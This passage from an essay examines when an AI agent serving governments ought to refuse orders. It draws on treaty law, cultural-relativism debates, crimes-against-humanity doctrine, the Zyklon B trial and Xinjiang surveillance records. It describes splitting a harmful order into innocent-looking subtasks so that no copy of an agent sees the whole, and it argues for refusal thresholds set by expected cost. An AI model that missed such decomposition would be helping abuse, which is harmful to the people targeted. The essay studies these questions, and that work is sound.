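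Suppose the French police told an AI agent to find veiled women in street footage and prepare the fines. The agent would refuse if its developer followed the Committee, but if the developer followed the European judges, it would accept the ban itself and still have to ask whether facial analysis was a proportionate way to enforce it. France is a party to both treaties, so checking its ratifications would not tell the developer which body to follow.

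The Committee has the better claim to interpret the ICCPR, since it monitors that treaty. But the European judges' reasons for restraint apply even more strongly to an AI agent. They thought that a court in Strasbourg knew less about British society than British officials did, and an agent with a few paragraphs of instructions knows less than the court. A developer could reasonably treat a split between two expert bodies as a sign that the order is not plainly unlawful, and have the agent obey while the women appeal. This would be hard on the women, who would pay the fines in the meantime. (Whether any single standard suits every society is the subject of a separate objection, about culture.)

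The case for deferring to national authorities is weaker when they want to identify people at a protest. They deserve less trust there because those people may be their critics, which is partly why the European margin of appreciation is narrow for political speech.

### Is the standard too vague to use?

The objection does not affect every right. If a prison service orders an agent to plan an interrogation under torture, the agent does not have to weigh the service's reasons, because no aim can justify torture. The agent must still judge some borderline cases, such as when harsh conditions become degrading treatment. The absolute ban on torture also does not answer the objection for privacy and assembly, where the ministry's reasons do count.

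For those rights, past decisions narrow the range of defensible answers. After *Glukhin* and the German screening case, it is difficult to argue in good faith that identifying everyone at a peaceful protest is a minor interference. The veil cases show the limits of precedent, but there the two bodies disagreed about a contested social practice. They are much closer on the surveillance of peaceful protest.

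Domestic law is often vague too. Glukhin needed to give notice only because he had used a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the Moscow court decided that a cardboard figure qualified because it had a prop to hold it up. The European judges doubted that anyone could have foreseen this interpretation. A law-following agent would have had to interpret the same phrase. Domestic law also involves balancing, since many constitutional courts use the proportionality test. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* argues that criticism of balancing has practical force only if there are convincing alternatives. Domestic law still has the advantage that a national court can settle what it means, whereas a developer who uses the ICCPR may have to choose between the Strasbourg court's interpretation and the Committee's.

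An agent can still use much of the test without doing the final balancing. It can ask for the order's legal basis and purpose, the evidence of the threat, and the reason a narrower search would not be enough. It can then decline if an answer is missing or if the stated aim is not one the treaty accepts. This is closer to checking a form than to judging a case, and it relies on the rule that the state has to justify its restrictions. Officials may respond with stock phrases or lies, but a written answer would still have helped Glukhin, who had to prove that the police had used a technology when they had no duty to record its use.

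An agent that does the balancing itself could choose to refuse only when the imbalance is extreme. Alexy discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Ralf Poscher to prohibit only "gross disproportionality", and answers that this is the ordinary test with some extra discretion for the state. Extra discretion is a drawback in a constitutional court, but it suits an agent that has little information and may choose labels unreliably. Researchers have begun to test how reliably language models choose them. If the agent refused only at 4 or above, it would have declined to identify Glukhin. It would have matched the faces in the worked example, where the result was 2, once the ministry had given plausible answers to its questions. A court might later condemn that search, but the ministry would already have the names.

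## The cultural-relativism objection

France defended its ban on face veils by appealing to an idea of how people there should live together. Other governments make similar appeals when they restrict blasphemy, conversion or divorce. Someone who objects to human rights law on cultural grounds could mean that moral norms are valid only within the culture that holds them, that human rights law is a Western product and serves Western power, or that societies may rank the same rights differently. These claims need separate answers, because a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

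### Norms that hold only within a culture

The best-known statement of relativism about human rights comes from the anthropologist Melville Herskovits. In 1947, while a UN commission was preparing the Universal Declaration, UNESCO surveyed opinion on human rights around the world. Herskovits replied that a universal list would encode European and American ideas of the individual and private property and would serve imperialism, according to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020). This fear was reasonable, since European empires still ruled most of Africa. He wrote in a personal capacity, but his text came to represent the association's position.

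Herskovits also made the philosophical claim that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". In *The Relative Universality of Human Rights (Revised)*, the political scientist Jack Donnelly (2006) quotes this line and objects that it treats culture as infallible. If a society's values class outsiders as inferior, the theory offers no standard for criticizing how the society treats them, so it supports genocidal cultures as readily as tolerant ones. Donnelly adds that relativists often confuse what a people values with what it has been forced to put up with.

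Taken literally, the claim that norms are valid only within a culture applies even to the bans on torture and extermination. But it gives an AI developer no reason to obey a government that orders torture or extermination, because the norm of respecting other cultures would also be valid only within a culture. A Californian company whose own culture condemns torture could follow that culture and decline to help.

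Anthropologists later abandoned the position. In 1999 members of the American Anthropological Association adopted the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*, which takes the Universal Declaration as its baseline and builds on the ICCPR and the conventions against torture and genocide. It includes a duty to protest when any society denies people the chance to realize their humanity. The 2020 statement keeps part of Herskovits's worry, warning that "No one jurisdiction ought to impose its own interpretation" of how to protect rights on another.

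### Western origins and Western power

Makau Mutua (2001), in *Savages, Victims, and Saviors*, argues that human rights advocates cast non-Western states and cultures as savages, their people as victims, and Western governments and charities as saviours. He sees human rights campaigners as successors to colonial administrators and missionaries. He thinks the West could impose its philosophy in 1948 because it dominated the early United Nations. But he wants people to build a new list of rights from the resources of all cultures, rather than reject human rights wholesale.

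The drafting history only partly supports him. Peng-chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the most influential drafters. Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings" in the first article. The states that voted for the Declaration included China, India, Pakistan, Egypt, Iran, Ethiopia and most of Latin America. Eight states abstained: the Soviet Union, five other communist states, South Africa, which was then introducing apartheid, and Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion. Pakistan's foreign minister defended that right as consistent with Islam.

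However, only four African countries were UN members in 1948, and one of them was South Africa. The 1966 vote on the ICCPR is better evidence, because dozens of former colonies had joined the UN by then. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by 106 votes to none.

Mutua doubts that most Third World states represent their peoples and cultures, so a count of votes would not persuade him. This is a fair point, but it also weakens the case of any government that cites culture to justify an order. If a state's vote for a treaty does not express its people's values, neither does its instruction to identify protesters. Mutua himself condemns rulers who use culture to justify repression.

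Calling human rights traditionally Western is also misleading. Donnelly argues that no society before the seventeenth century widely accepted equal and inalienable rights for every individual. The ancient Greeks kept slaves, and medieval Europeans would have seen equal political rights as an offence against God's order. In his account, Europeans developed the idea because powerful markets and bureaucratic states were breaking up the communities that had protected people. Markets and states have since brought the same dangers to other parts of the world.

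The face-matching order fits this account well. No culture has a traditional practice of comparing faces in a crowd with an identity register. Cameras, registers and interior ministries are features of the modern state, and they threaten a protester in Nairobi in much the same way as one in Berlin.

Mutua accuses the large human rights organizations, which are mostly Western, of concentrating on the Third World and neglecting abuses at home. An AI company would repeat this fault if its model refused an order from a Kenyan ministry but obeyed the same order from an American agency. The company can test for this bias by giving the model the same order twice, changing only the country.

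He also describes how Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president, used Serbs' resentment of the West to weaken the effect of his indictment for war crimes. An interior minister could similarly tell voters that a foreign company had vetoed their law, and might become more popular for it. This risk gives the developer a reason to cite a text that the country helped to write, where one exists, though it does not show that the agent should have obeyed.

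### The same rights in a different order

Asian governments preparing for a world conference on human rights adopted the United Nations' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993). They accepted that human rights are universal but called for attention to "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion. They opposed attaching human rights conditions to development aid and called poverty one of the major obstacles to enjoying rights. They also reaffirmed the principles of the Universal Declaration, encouraged states to ratify the ICCPR, and stressed that no violation of human rights can be justified, although critics often treat the declaration as a rejection of human rights law.

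China has given the clearest ranking of human rights. A 1991 government white paper called the right to subsistence the most important human right, without which the others are out of the question, and later official papers placed development alongside it. In line with this ranking, China has ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights but not the ICCPR. Of the two treaties, the United States has ratified only the ICCPR.

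A poor country can reasonably spend money on food before courts, but it is harder to defend a government that uses this priority to justify silencing people. In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, Amartya Sen (1997) found little evidence that suppressing political rights helps an economy grow. Supporters of authoritarian rule point to Singapore and China, but Africa's fastest-growing country at the time, Botswana, was a democracy. Sen also argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Between 23 and 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958 to 1961, when nobody could publicly force the government to change course.

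A government that sincerely puts subsistence first therefore has a reason to protect protest. If the people in the ministry's footage were protesting food shortages, compiling a list of their names would frighten off the people best placed to warn officials that others were going hungry.

Sen also disputes the claim that Asian cultures value order over freedom. He cites the Indian emperor Ashoka, who had inscriptions on religious tolerance carved in stone across his empire in the third century BC. He also cites Confucius, who was asked by a disciple how to serve a prince and answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." Sen uses these examples to show that governments that speak of "Asian values" draw on only one strand of a varied tradition, though he does not present either man as a democrat. The people whose rights are in dispute are also Asians, and just before the governments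 met in Bangkok, more than a hundred organizations from the region issued their own declaration, saying they would not tolerate cultural practices that violate universal human rights.

Later in 1993 the world conference adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* by consensus. China and Singapore joined the consensus, though they had argued at the conference for more room for regional differences. The Vienna text keeps the Bangkok Declaration's phrase about particularities but adds that states must protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". Diplomats wrote that sentence so that each side could quote half of it, but the half about particularities creates no exemption. The text also states that a lack of development does not justify restricting internationally recognized rights.

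### Arguing from inside a tradition

The Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im worries that people will not uphold rights that seem foreign to them. He argues that believers have to find grounds for human rights in their own traditions, through debate within each culture and then between cultures. Beginning such a debate can be dangerous. In 1985 Sudan's government hanged his teacher, the Muslim reformer Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, for apostasy after Taha had opposed its version of Islamic law. The government then claimed to speak for a tradition whose critics it had killed or frightened.

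An-Na'im's approach can lead to an overlapping consensus, the idea that Gabriel applies to AI. Donnelly thinks such a consensus on human rights already largely exists and that most people support it voluntarily, though he admits that Western governments have influenced it. He distinguishes three levels of agreement. People may share a concept, such as freedom of religion, but hold different conceptions of what it includes, and each conception can be put into practice in many ways. He expects the most agreement about concepts and welcomes variety in practice.

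### A narrow core and its edges

Comparing regional human rights texts is one way to test where agreement ends. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African governments adopted in 1981, gives individuals duties to their families and communities as well as rights. The non-binding ASEAN Human Rights Declaration, which ten South-East Asian governments adopted in 2012, also balances rights against duties. Both prohibit torture and slavery, as the ICCPR does. Governments accused of torture or extermination usually deny it instead of citing their culture.

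Even this core is partly disputed. An-Na'im examined the amputation of a thief's hand, a punishment the Quran prescribes. He thought many Muslims could not accept an outsider's verdict that it is cruel, and that only reinterpretation from within Islam was likely to end it. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that the ICCPR's ban on torture and cruel treatment covers corporal punishment. Singapore, which is not a party to the treaty, still lawfully sentences offenders to caning. A developer can say that all regions condemn torturing a suspect for information, but not that they all agree about court-ordered punishments.

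They differ more openly about whether a person may leave a religion:

| Text | What it protects | Does it mention changing religion? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, Article 18 | Thought, conscience and religion | Yes |
| ICCPR, Article 18 | Thought, conscience and religion | Indirectly: people may "have or adopt" a religion of their choice |
| African Charter, Article 8 | Conscience and the free practice of religion, "subject to law and order" | No |
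| ASEAN Declaration, Article 22 | Thought, conscience and religion | No |

The ICCPR's wording on religious freedom is a compromise with governments that objected to the plainer wording of the 1948 Universal Declaration, though the Human Rights Committee reads it as protecting the right to change religion. Most schools of Islamic law deny Muslims that right. Donnelly thinks a ban on apostasy is "probably" compatible with the Universal Declaration, because it limits one part of a freedom that most Islamic countries otherwise support and has deep roots in doctrine. He thinks a state might refuse converts some benefits that human rights do not guarantee, but executing them goes far beyond what he would tolerate. In general, he thinks outsiders should tolerate a practice less the more coercive it is.

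Under this rule, an AI agent could comply if a religious affairs ministry asked it to remove converts from a list of people eligible for subsidized pilgrimages, but it should decline if prosecutors wanted the same converts' names in order to seek death sentences. Blasphemy cases could be handled the same way. The Human Rights Committee considers most blasphemy laws incompatible with the ICCPR, but helping to process a small fine does much less harm than helping to execute someone.

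Refusal can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, especially in family law. Suppose a court uses an agent to divide estates under a statute that gives a daughter half of her brother's share. The statute discriminates against her, but if the agent refuses to calculate the shares, she may wait years for any inheritance. The agent would do better to complete the work and point out the conflict with the treaty.

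The same tolerance applies to Western states. Donnelly considers the American refusal to ban the advocacy of hatred one of the strongest cases for a justified departure from an international norm, because it protects another important right and has a long constitutional history. The Carnegie Council's *Constructing Human Rights in the Age of Globalization* (2003) points to disputes within the West, particularly in the United States, and rejects the assumption that the main disagreement is between the West and everyone else.

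### One company's reading, everywhere

The Human Rights Committee also applies one reading of the ICCPR to many cultures, but under conditions that no AI company meets. States elect its members, and the treaty requires them to consider the representation of different civilizations and legal systems. A government can argue its side before the Committee and then decline to follow its views, as France did when it kept its veil ban. An AI developer's staff may come largely from one country, and its model may lean towards Western values that nobody chose to give it.

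A single reading would also remove some of the variety that Donnelly thinks desirable. Judges in Jakarta, Cairo and Texas hold different conceptions of religious freedom and argue about them with their own colleagues. If all their offices relied on one model, its developer would in effect pick one conception for all three places, and the debate within each culture that An-Na'im describes would have less influence on what officials do.

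A developer can reduce this problem by applying the core prohibitions identically everywhere and giving local institutions more discretion on contested rights. It should also look at how regional bodies have interpreted their texts, because the wording alone may favour governments. The African Charter, for example, protects the expression of opinions only "within the law", which seems to let any statute override the right. In a 1998 case against Nigeria, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights rejected that reading and held that international standards prevail over conflicting national law. South-East Asia has no regional human rights court, and the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration allows limits for reasons as broad as public morality and the general welfare, so an agent that deferred to the declaration would often be deferring to the government.

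Cultural grounds would justify little extra tolerance for the face-matching order. The African Charter has no article on privacy, so an agent relying on it would have to cite the right of assembly, while the ASEAN Declaration covers both rights. In either case, the ministry would still have to name a community that regards the secret listing of peaceful protesters as part of its way of life, and the people on the list would probably belong to that community too.

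## Crimes against humanity as a threshold for refusal

A developer could avoid many of the disputes over culture, ratification and balancing by having an AI agent refuse a government's order only if carrying it out would contribute to a crime against humanity. Few orders come close to that threshold. Almost all governments condemn such crimes, and no state can legalize them because the prohibition is a peremptory norm. A clerk who knowingly drew up lists for a mass deportation could not use an order as a defence, so an agent that refused the same work would be following a rule that already binds people.

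### The elements of Article 7

Article 7 of the International Criminal Court's statute lists eleven kinds of act: murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation or forcible transfer, unlawful imprisonment, torture, rape and other grave sexual violence, persecution, enforced disappearance, apartheid, and other inhumane acts that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury.

Some of these acts can involve office work. Extermination includes cutting people off from food or medicine to destroy part of a population. An official could do this by deleting names from a ration register. Enforced disappearance includes refusing to admit that the state is holding someone, so an agent that answered relatives' enquiries with denials could be taking part in one.

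Domestic law still plays a small role in the definitions. The definition of torture excludes pain that comes only from "lawful sanctions", and the ban on deportation protects only people who are "lawfully present". A government might try to exploit these phrases by legalizing a brutal punishment or cancelling a minority's residence permits. The attempt would probably fail, because Article 21 requires the Court to interpret its law consistently with internationally recognized human rights.

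A listed act is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. "Widespread" refers to scale and "systematic" to organization, and either is enough. Article 7 defines an attack as a course of conduct that involves multiple listed acts and follows the policy of a state or organization. It need not be military, and it can happen in peacetime, in prisons and offices. A wave of murders by unconnected criminals would not qualify, because the murders follow no such policy, and neither would a president's isolated order to kill one rival, because it is a single act.

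The person who commits the act must also know about the attack, though not every detail of it. A guard who beats a prisoner without knowing of any wider attack commits an ordinary crime rather than a crime against humanity.

### Persecution and lists of people

Persecution is the listed act closest to what data systems do. The statute defines it as the intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights, contrary to international law, because of a group's identity. The grounds include politics, race, nationality, ethnicity, culture, religion and gender, and databases routinely sort people by these categories. A police system that uses records of religion to choose whom to detain may well deprive people of fundamental rights, though a census that only records the same information does not.

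Severe discrimination counts as persecution only if it is connected with another listed act or with another crime that the Court can try, such as genocide or a war crime. If a state bars a religious minority from universities and public jobs but does not imprison, deport or physically harm anyone, that connection is probably missing. If the police also jail members of the minority without lawful grounds, the exclusion can count as persecution, provided it is part of the same attack.

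Officials compile the list before they make the arrests. A court can later trace the arrests back to the list, but when the agent does its work, the connection between them may exist only in the ministry's plans. If an order selects people by religion, ethnicity or politics, the agent should therefore ask what will happen to them, and decline if they are to be detained without charge.

The protesters in the face-matching order could count as a political group. But the order mentions no other listed act, and identifying them once probably doesn't deprive them of rights severely enough to be persecution. If the ministry had already jailed hundreds of people from earlier protests without trial, the same order might contribute to persecution.

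### Purpose or knowledge

An AI agent that processes data for a crime would usually be assisting the officials who commit it, so the rules on complicity matter more than the rules for the main offenders. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. Article 25(3)(d) covers other intentional contributions to a crime committed by a group with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime.

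Lawyers disagree about what "purpose" means in Article 25(3)(c). Suppose a company sells a database to a secret police force, knowing that the force will use it to find people to torture. On a strict reading, the seller is not an accomplice if its purpose was to make money. On a looser reading, the seller is an accomplice if it meant to assist the police, even if it did not want the torture.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a knowledge standard. In *Furundžija* (1998), it held that an accomplice only has to know that his acts assist the crime. Supporters of the strict reading answer that the states that drafted the Rome Statute chose different words. Article 25(3)(d) makes the dispute less important, since knowledge is enough there and officials who run a campaign of persecution could well be a group with a common purpose. (Lawsuits against Cisco and other technology suppliers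 have raised the same dispute.)

A rule for refusal should require an AI agent to refuse when it knows its help would contribute to a crime against humanity, even if contributing is not its purpose. Under a purpose standard, the agent could help with almost anything, because it could always describe its purpose as completing the task. The purpose standard makes more sense in criminal law, where it keeps people from going to prison for doing ordinary business with a customer who commits crimes.

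### The Zyklon B case

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a pest-control firm, for a war crime. The firm arranged sales of Zyklon B, a prussic acid gas used to kill lice and other vermin. The SS bought it and used it to murder people at Auschwitz and other camps. The firm never handled this gas, because the manufacturer sent it directly to the customer. According to the law report, *The Zyklon B Case*, prosecutors charged the men with supplying the gas "well knowing" how the SS would use it.

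The owner, Bruno Tesch, denied knowing that the gas was used to kill people, and his lawyer argued that supplying a product with legitimate uses was not a crime. But a former bookkeeper testified that he had read Tesch's own account of a meeting with army leaders, in which Tesch proposed killing Jews with the gas in the same way as vermin. A stenographer recalled Tesch telling her that people were dying this way.

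The prosecution had no such direct evidence against Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher, so it relied on his position. Weinbacher ran the firm while Tesch travelled for up to 200 days a year, could read all the books, and earned a commission on profits. The prosecutor argued that he must have known what Tesch knew, and put the deliveries to Auschwitz at nearly two tons a month by early 1944. Weinbacher's lawyer replied that killing people took far less gas than killing insects, so the extra amount would not have stood out. The court convicted both men, and the British authorities hanged them.

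The court acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn. The judge advocate, summing up the case for the court, had said that no amount of knowledge would make Drosihn guilty if he could not influence or prevent the deliveries.

The case supports a test of knowledge combined with control. Neither the charge nor the summing-up required proof that Tesch wanted anyone dead. But the law report records no reasoned judgment, so the case cannot settle the dispute over the word "purpose" in the Rome Statute, which was written half a century later.

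An AI company that knows what a ministry is doing, and can end the service, is in a position like Tesch's. An engineer there who has no say over the contract is more like Drosihn. The agent has some control too, because it can decline its own part of the work. Tesch's lawyer asked for a lighter sentence, arguing that the SS would have achieved its aims without him. Governments and suppliers could likewise argue that an agent's refusal would change nothing. That may often be true, but the argument did not win Tesch a lighter sentence.

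### Knowledge without a mind

It is unclear whether an AI agent knows or intends anything in the sense the statute requires. *Law-Following AI* proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, because they can understand laws, reason about them and try to comply. A developer who takes this approach must decide what information should lead an agent to refuse, and can do so without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

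Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a civilian superior can be responsible for crimes by subordinates if he "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A developer could adapt this wording by dropping "consciously" and having the agent decline if the information it has clearly indicates both that officials are committing or about to commit a crime against humanity and that its work would contribute. Auditors could then check the agent's decisions against the records it saw, without needing a theory of its inner life.

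Article 28 sets a stricter standard for military commanders, who can be liable for crimes they did not know about but should have. Under this standard, an agent might have to search for evidence of crimes before doing any work, and a ministry could reasonably object to software that investigates it.

The officials' intentions still matter. An act is persecution, for example, only if they deprive people of rights because of the group those people belong to. The agent would have to infer the officials' reason from the order, the criteria for selecting people, and the officials' answers to its questions.

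The developer must also decide how certain the agent has to be before it refuses. The International Criminal Court needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime before it issues an arrest warrant, substantial grounds before it sends the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt before it convicts. Article 22 also requires the Court to resolve any ambiguity in the definition of a crime in favour of the accused. These rules protect people from wrongful punishment, but a refusal punishes nobody, so the standard for an arrest warrant seems high enough for the agent, though a mistaken refusal can still delay lawful work.

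### The elements applied to Xinjiang

From 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang, a region in western China, placed large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities in what the government called vocational training centres. It described them as a measure against terrorism and extremism, and claimed that people could leave whenever they liked.

OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, examined laws, official statistics, satellite images and leaked police files. It also interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities across Xinjiang. No interviewee who had been in a centre could leave it freely. One apparently official list gave reasons for sending people to the centres, including wearing a veil, having too many children and applying for a passport. Other documents described a police platform that flagged people for possible detention,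 apparently sometimes just for downloading Islamic material or contacting people abroad.

The table compares what OHCHR concluded with the face-matching order taken alone.

| Element of Article 7 | Xinjiang, according to OHCHR | Face-matching order |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful imprisonment | "Reasonable to conclude" that large-scale arbitrary detention occurred | None |
| Torture | Allegations credible, exact extent unclear | None |
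| Enforced disappearance | Some family separations "may amount" to it | None |
| Persecution | Discriminatory detention and restrictions, but no conclusion that names persecution | Possible political group, but no link to another listed act |
| Widespread or systematic | Centres across the whole region, holding a substantial proportion of the minorities | One protest |
| State policy | Detention "pursuant to law and policy" | A statute and an order, but no policy of committing listed acts |
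| Knowledge of the attack | No conclusion about any individual | No attack to know about |

OHCHR stated without qualification that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang, but concluded only that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It did not say which of the listed acts it had in mind, and it declined to confirm any estimate of the number of detainees. Amnesty International's *Long-delayed UN report must spur accountability for crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* pointed out that the organization had already concluded that the abuses were crimes against humanity.

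OHCHR reasonably wrote "may" because it cannot put anyone on trial and was not examining what particular officials knew. But an agent that waited for a court or the UN to declare a crime against humanity could still treat OHCHR's conclusion as insufficient, so a refusal rule should not depend on an official finding. Under the "clearly indicates" rule, an agent on the police platform should have refused to flag people in 2018 if its information showed that the police were detaining Muslims across the region, indefinitely and without charge, for ordinary religious conduct.

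An agent that followed only domestic law might instead have refused at first and then obeyed once the rules changed. The wave of placements began in April 2017, but the regional rules did not authorize the centres until October 2018. Some experts argued that even the new rules were inadequate under Chinese law, because only the national legislature can authorize detention, so a very careful agent might have continued to refuse.

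### Too late and too narrow

OHCHR began receiving allegations in late 2017 and published its assessment on 31 August 2022. By then the government claimed to have closed the centres. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) and three other organizations were still asking the High Commissioner to report publicly on what had happened since the assessment. An agent that waited for such findings before refusing would have helped throughout the period they covered. To refuse in time, it would have to recognize the crime much earlier, possibly from one small part of the work.

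The threshold also leaves out most repression. A government can censor newspapers, ban the opposition, read everyone's messages and rig an election without committing a crime against humanity. Even jailing a dozen journalists may not amount to a widespread or systematic attack. An agent that used only this threshold would help a ministry identify protesters from their faces. If the ministry later began imprisoning its critics on a large scale, the agent would refuse to help, but the ministry would already have the protesters' addresses.

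The threshold also leaves out isolated torture, even though the ban on torture is a peremptory norm. Interrogators who torture one prisoner commit a crime against humanity only if the torture is part of a wider attack. That requirement separates international crimes from crimes that national courts normally handle, a distinction that an agent deciding whether to help with torture has no reason to apply.

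A developer could therefore have the agent refuse to help with any murder, torture or enforced disappearance, whether or not it is part of an attack. Evidence of an attack would matter mainly for ambiguous tasks, such as compiling lists or planning transport. This rule would close the gap without requiring the agent to weigh privacy against public safety, but it would still not cover the face-matching order.

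### The proposed convention

Separate treaties oblige states to prevent and punish genocide and torture, but no such treaty exists for crimes against humanity. The International Law Commission completed draft articles for one in 2019. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Development of the Crimes Against Humanity Convention*, the UN General Assembly decided in December 2024 to hold a conference on the draft in 2028 and 2029. A preparatory committee met in New York in January 2026 and will meet again from 12 to 15 April 2027, according to the United Nations.

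Governments had until 30 April 2026 to propose amendments to the convention. International Law Blog's *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity* (2026) reports that they submitted a significant number, some of which would create a body to monitor the treaty. ECCHR, a legal organization based in Berlin, wants the convention to include gender apartheid, citing the oppression of women in Afghanistan and elsewhere. The Rome Statute's definition of apartheid covers only domination by one racial group over another, though the treatment of Afghan women could count as gender persecution.

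The Commission's draft would require member states to make crimes against humanity an offence under their own law. An agent that followed only domestic law could then cite a local statute when refusing to take part. The draft also calls on states to make companies liable where appropriate, whereas the International Criminal Court can try only people. These duties would bind only states that joined, and no state can join until the conference adopts a text. A monitoring body might issue warnings sooner than OHCHR did in Xinjiang, but it would need access to the places where the abuses were happening, which OHCHR spent years trying to get.

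## Recognizing a crime from one piece of the work

Even OHCHR, with all its evidence, concluded only that the detentions in Xinjiang might be crimes against humanity. An AI agent that did one part of the work would have much less evidence. The crime depends on a wider attack, but the agent may see only a request to merge two databases, translate some interviews or draw up a timetable for buses that could be going to a flood shelter or to a camp.

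### Five tasks from one order

The face-matching order is easy to question because it comes as one instruction with the protest footage attached. Suppose the ministry's IT department instead split the order into five tasks and gave each to a separate copy of the agent.

| Task | An ordinary use | What it reveals about the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract the clearest image of each face from some video | Finding witnesses to an accident | There was a large crowd, perhaps with banners |
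| 2. Convert the identity register's photographs into numerical templates | Upgrading a passport system | Almost nothing |
| 3. Compare two sets of templates and return the closest pairs | Finding people who hold two passports | One set is small and the other is enormous |
| 4. Look up names and addresses for a list of register numbers | Posting tax notices | Someone selected these people for an unstated reason |
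| 5. Sort a list of addresses by police district | Warning residents about burglaries | The police will probably receive the list |

The agent doing the third task identifies the protesters but sees only numbers. The fifth task suggests who wants the list, but by then the matching is complete. No copy of the agent learns both that these people attended a protest and that the police want their addresses.

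A ministry that gives an AI only one piece of a task may not be hiding anything, since large offices routinely divide work. But someone could also deliberately split a harmful task into pieces that look innocent. Anthropic anticipates this from users in its constitution for the model Claude, and safety researchers study the same problem.

Clerks also see only part of the work, but they know more about the world around them. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post by an OpenAI researcher, describes a hypothetical tax agency that replaces its staff with AI agents and then audits its leaders' political enemies. Even a well-designed agent might have no information about why it was given a particular name. A human auditor goes home and reads the news, whereas a language model keeps no memory from one task to the next. A developer can give an agent memory and access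 to the news, but a ministry that runs it may be able to switch both off.

### What one screen showed in Xinjiang

The police in Xinjiang also divided their work into small tasks. Officials used a phone app to exchange information with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the system that picked out people for possible detention. Researchers for Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) obtained a copy of the app and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it.

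An official using the app first chose a setting from a menu, such as a home visit, the street or a "political education camp". He then entered details including the person's height, blood type and political affiliation. In some settings he also had to say whether the person belonged to one of 36 types that the authorities were watching. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), these types included people who had stopped using smartphones and people who did not "socialize with neighbors".

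The platform also sent officials alerts. An alert about unusual electricity use gave the dates and the meter reading. The official had to find the reason and select it from a menu that included "renovation" and "farmer", then decide whether the police should investigate further. Other alerts concerned drivers who bought petrol for a car registered to someone else, phones that the system had lost track of, and people who had stayed abroad too long.

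An agent that processed only the electricity alerts could have mistaken them for a power company's search for faulty meters. Most of the behaviour the app flagged had no connection with religion or ethnicity. Some of its menus were more revealing. If an identity card had dropped out of the system's records, for example, an official could choose "subjected to political education" as the explanation.

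Human Rights Watch had no password for the app, so it never saw the live data, and it called the central system "largely a black box". It had the whole app but still misread one fragment. It first reported that the app used facial recognition from a company called Face++ to check identity photographs, then found that the Face++ code did not work.

A leaked spreadsheet that Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed shows the connection with the camps more clearly. It lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, with the date and reason for each detention, the facility or cell number, and the batch in which the platform flagged the person. The platform had flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister. An agent sorting the spreadsheet would have seen that people were in cells because of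 calls like these, which an agent searching only phone records would not have seen.

### How much one fragment proves

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives a sense of how much an agent should conclude from one fragment. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of the tasks an agent receives from a ministry contribute to persecution, so the odds are 1 to 99. (A developer might start higher in a country at high risk of atrocities.) The agent then notices something, such as a column for religion, that is three times likelier in a task that contributes to persecution than in a lawful one. It multiplies the odds by three:

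$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3 = \frac{3}{99}$$

Odds of 3 to 99 correspond to a probability of 3 in 102, or about 3%. Ten independent fragments of this kind multiply the odds by three ten times:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3^{10} = \frac{59{,}049}{99} \approx 596$$

The odds are now about 596 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. Some evidence should lead the agent to lower the odds, such as a letter in the file telling people how to appeal to a court.

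Real fragments are rarely independent. They would be independent if, once the agent knew whether persecution was under way, seeing one fragment did not help it predict the next. Suppose the ministry copies ten files from a register that has a column for religion. All ten will have the column for the same reason, so the other nine add no evidence and the probability should stay at 3%. If each of those nine multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 3, the probability rises to about 14%. An agent that treated the ten files as independent would be almost certain of a crime despite having very little evidence for it.

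A single copy of the agent would not see all ten fragments. The ministry may spread them over several months, offices and contractors, and give some of the work to clerks. If ten copies each saw one independent fragment, each would put the probability of a crime at only 3%, although together they would have enough evidence to be nearly certain.

### When to refuse

An agent can make two kinds of mistake. It can refuse a lawful task, at a cost of $C_R$, or it can help with a crime, at a cost of $C_C$. If $p$ is the probability that the task contributes to a crime, the expected cost of refusing is $(1-p)C_R$ and the expected cost of complying is $pC_C$. The agent should refuse when complying has the higher expected cost:

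$$pC_C > (1-p)C_R \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_R}{C_R + C_C}$$

If helping with a crime and wrongly refusing are equally bad, the agent should refuse when $p$, the probability that the work is part of a crime, is above 50%. If helping is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. An agent that has seen one fragment and puts the probability at 3% should refuse if helping would be more than 33 times as bad.

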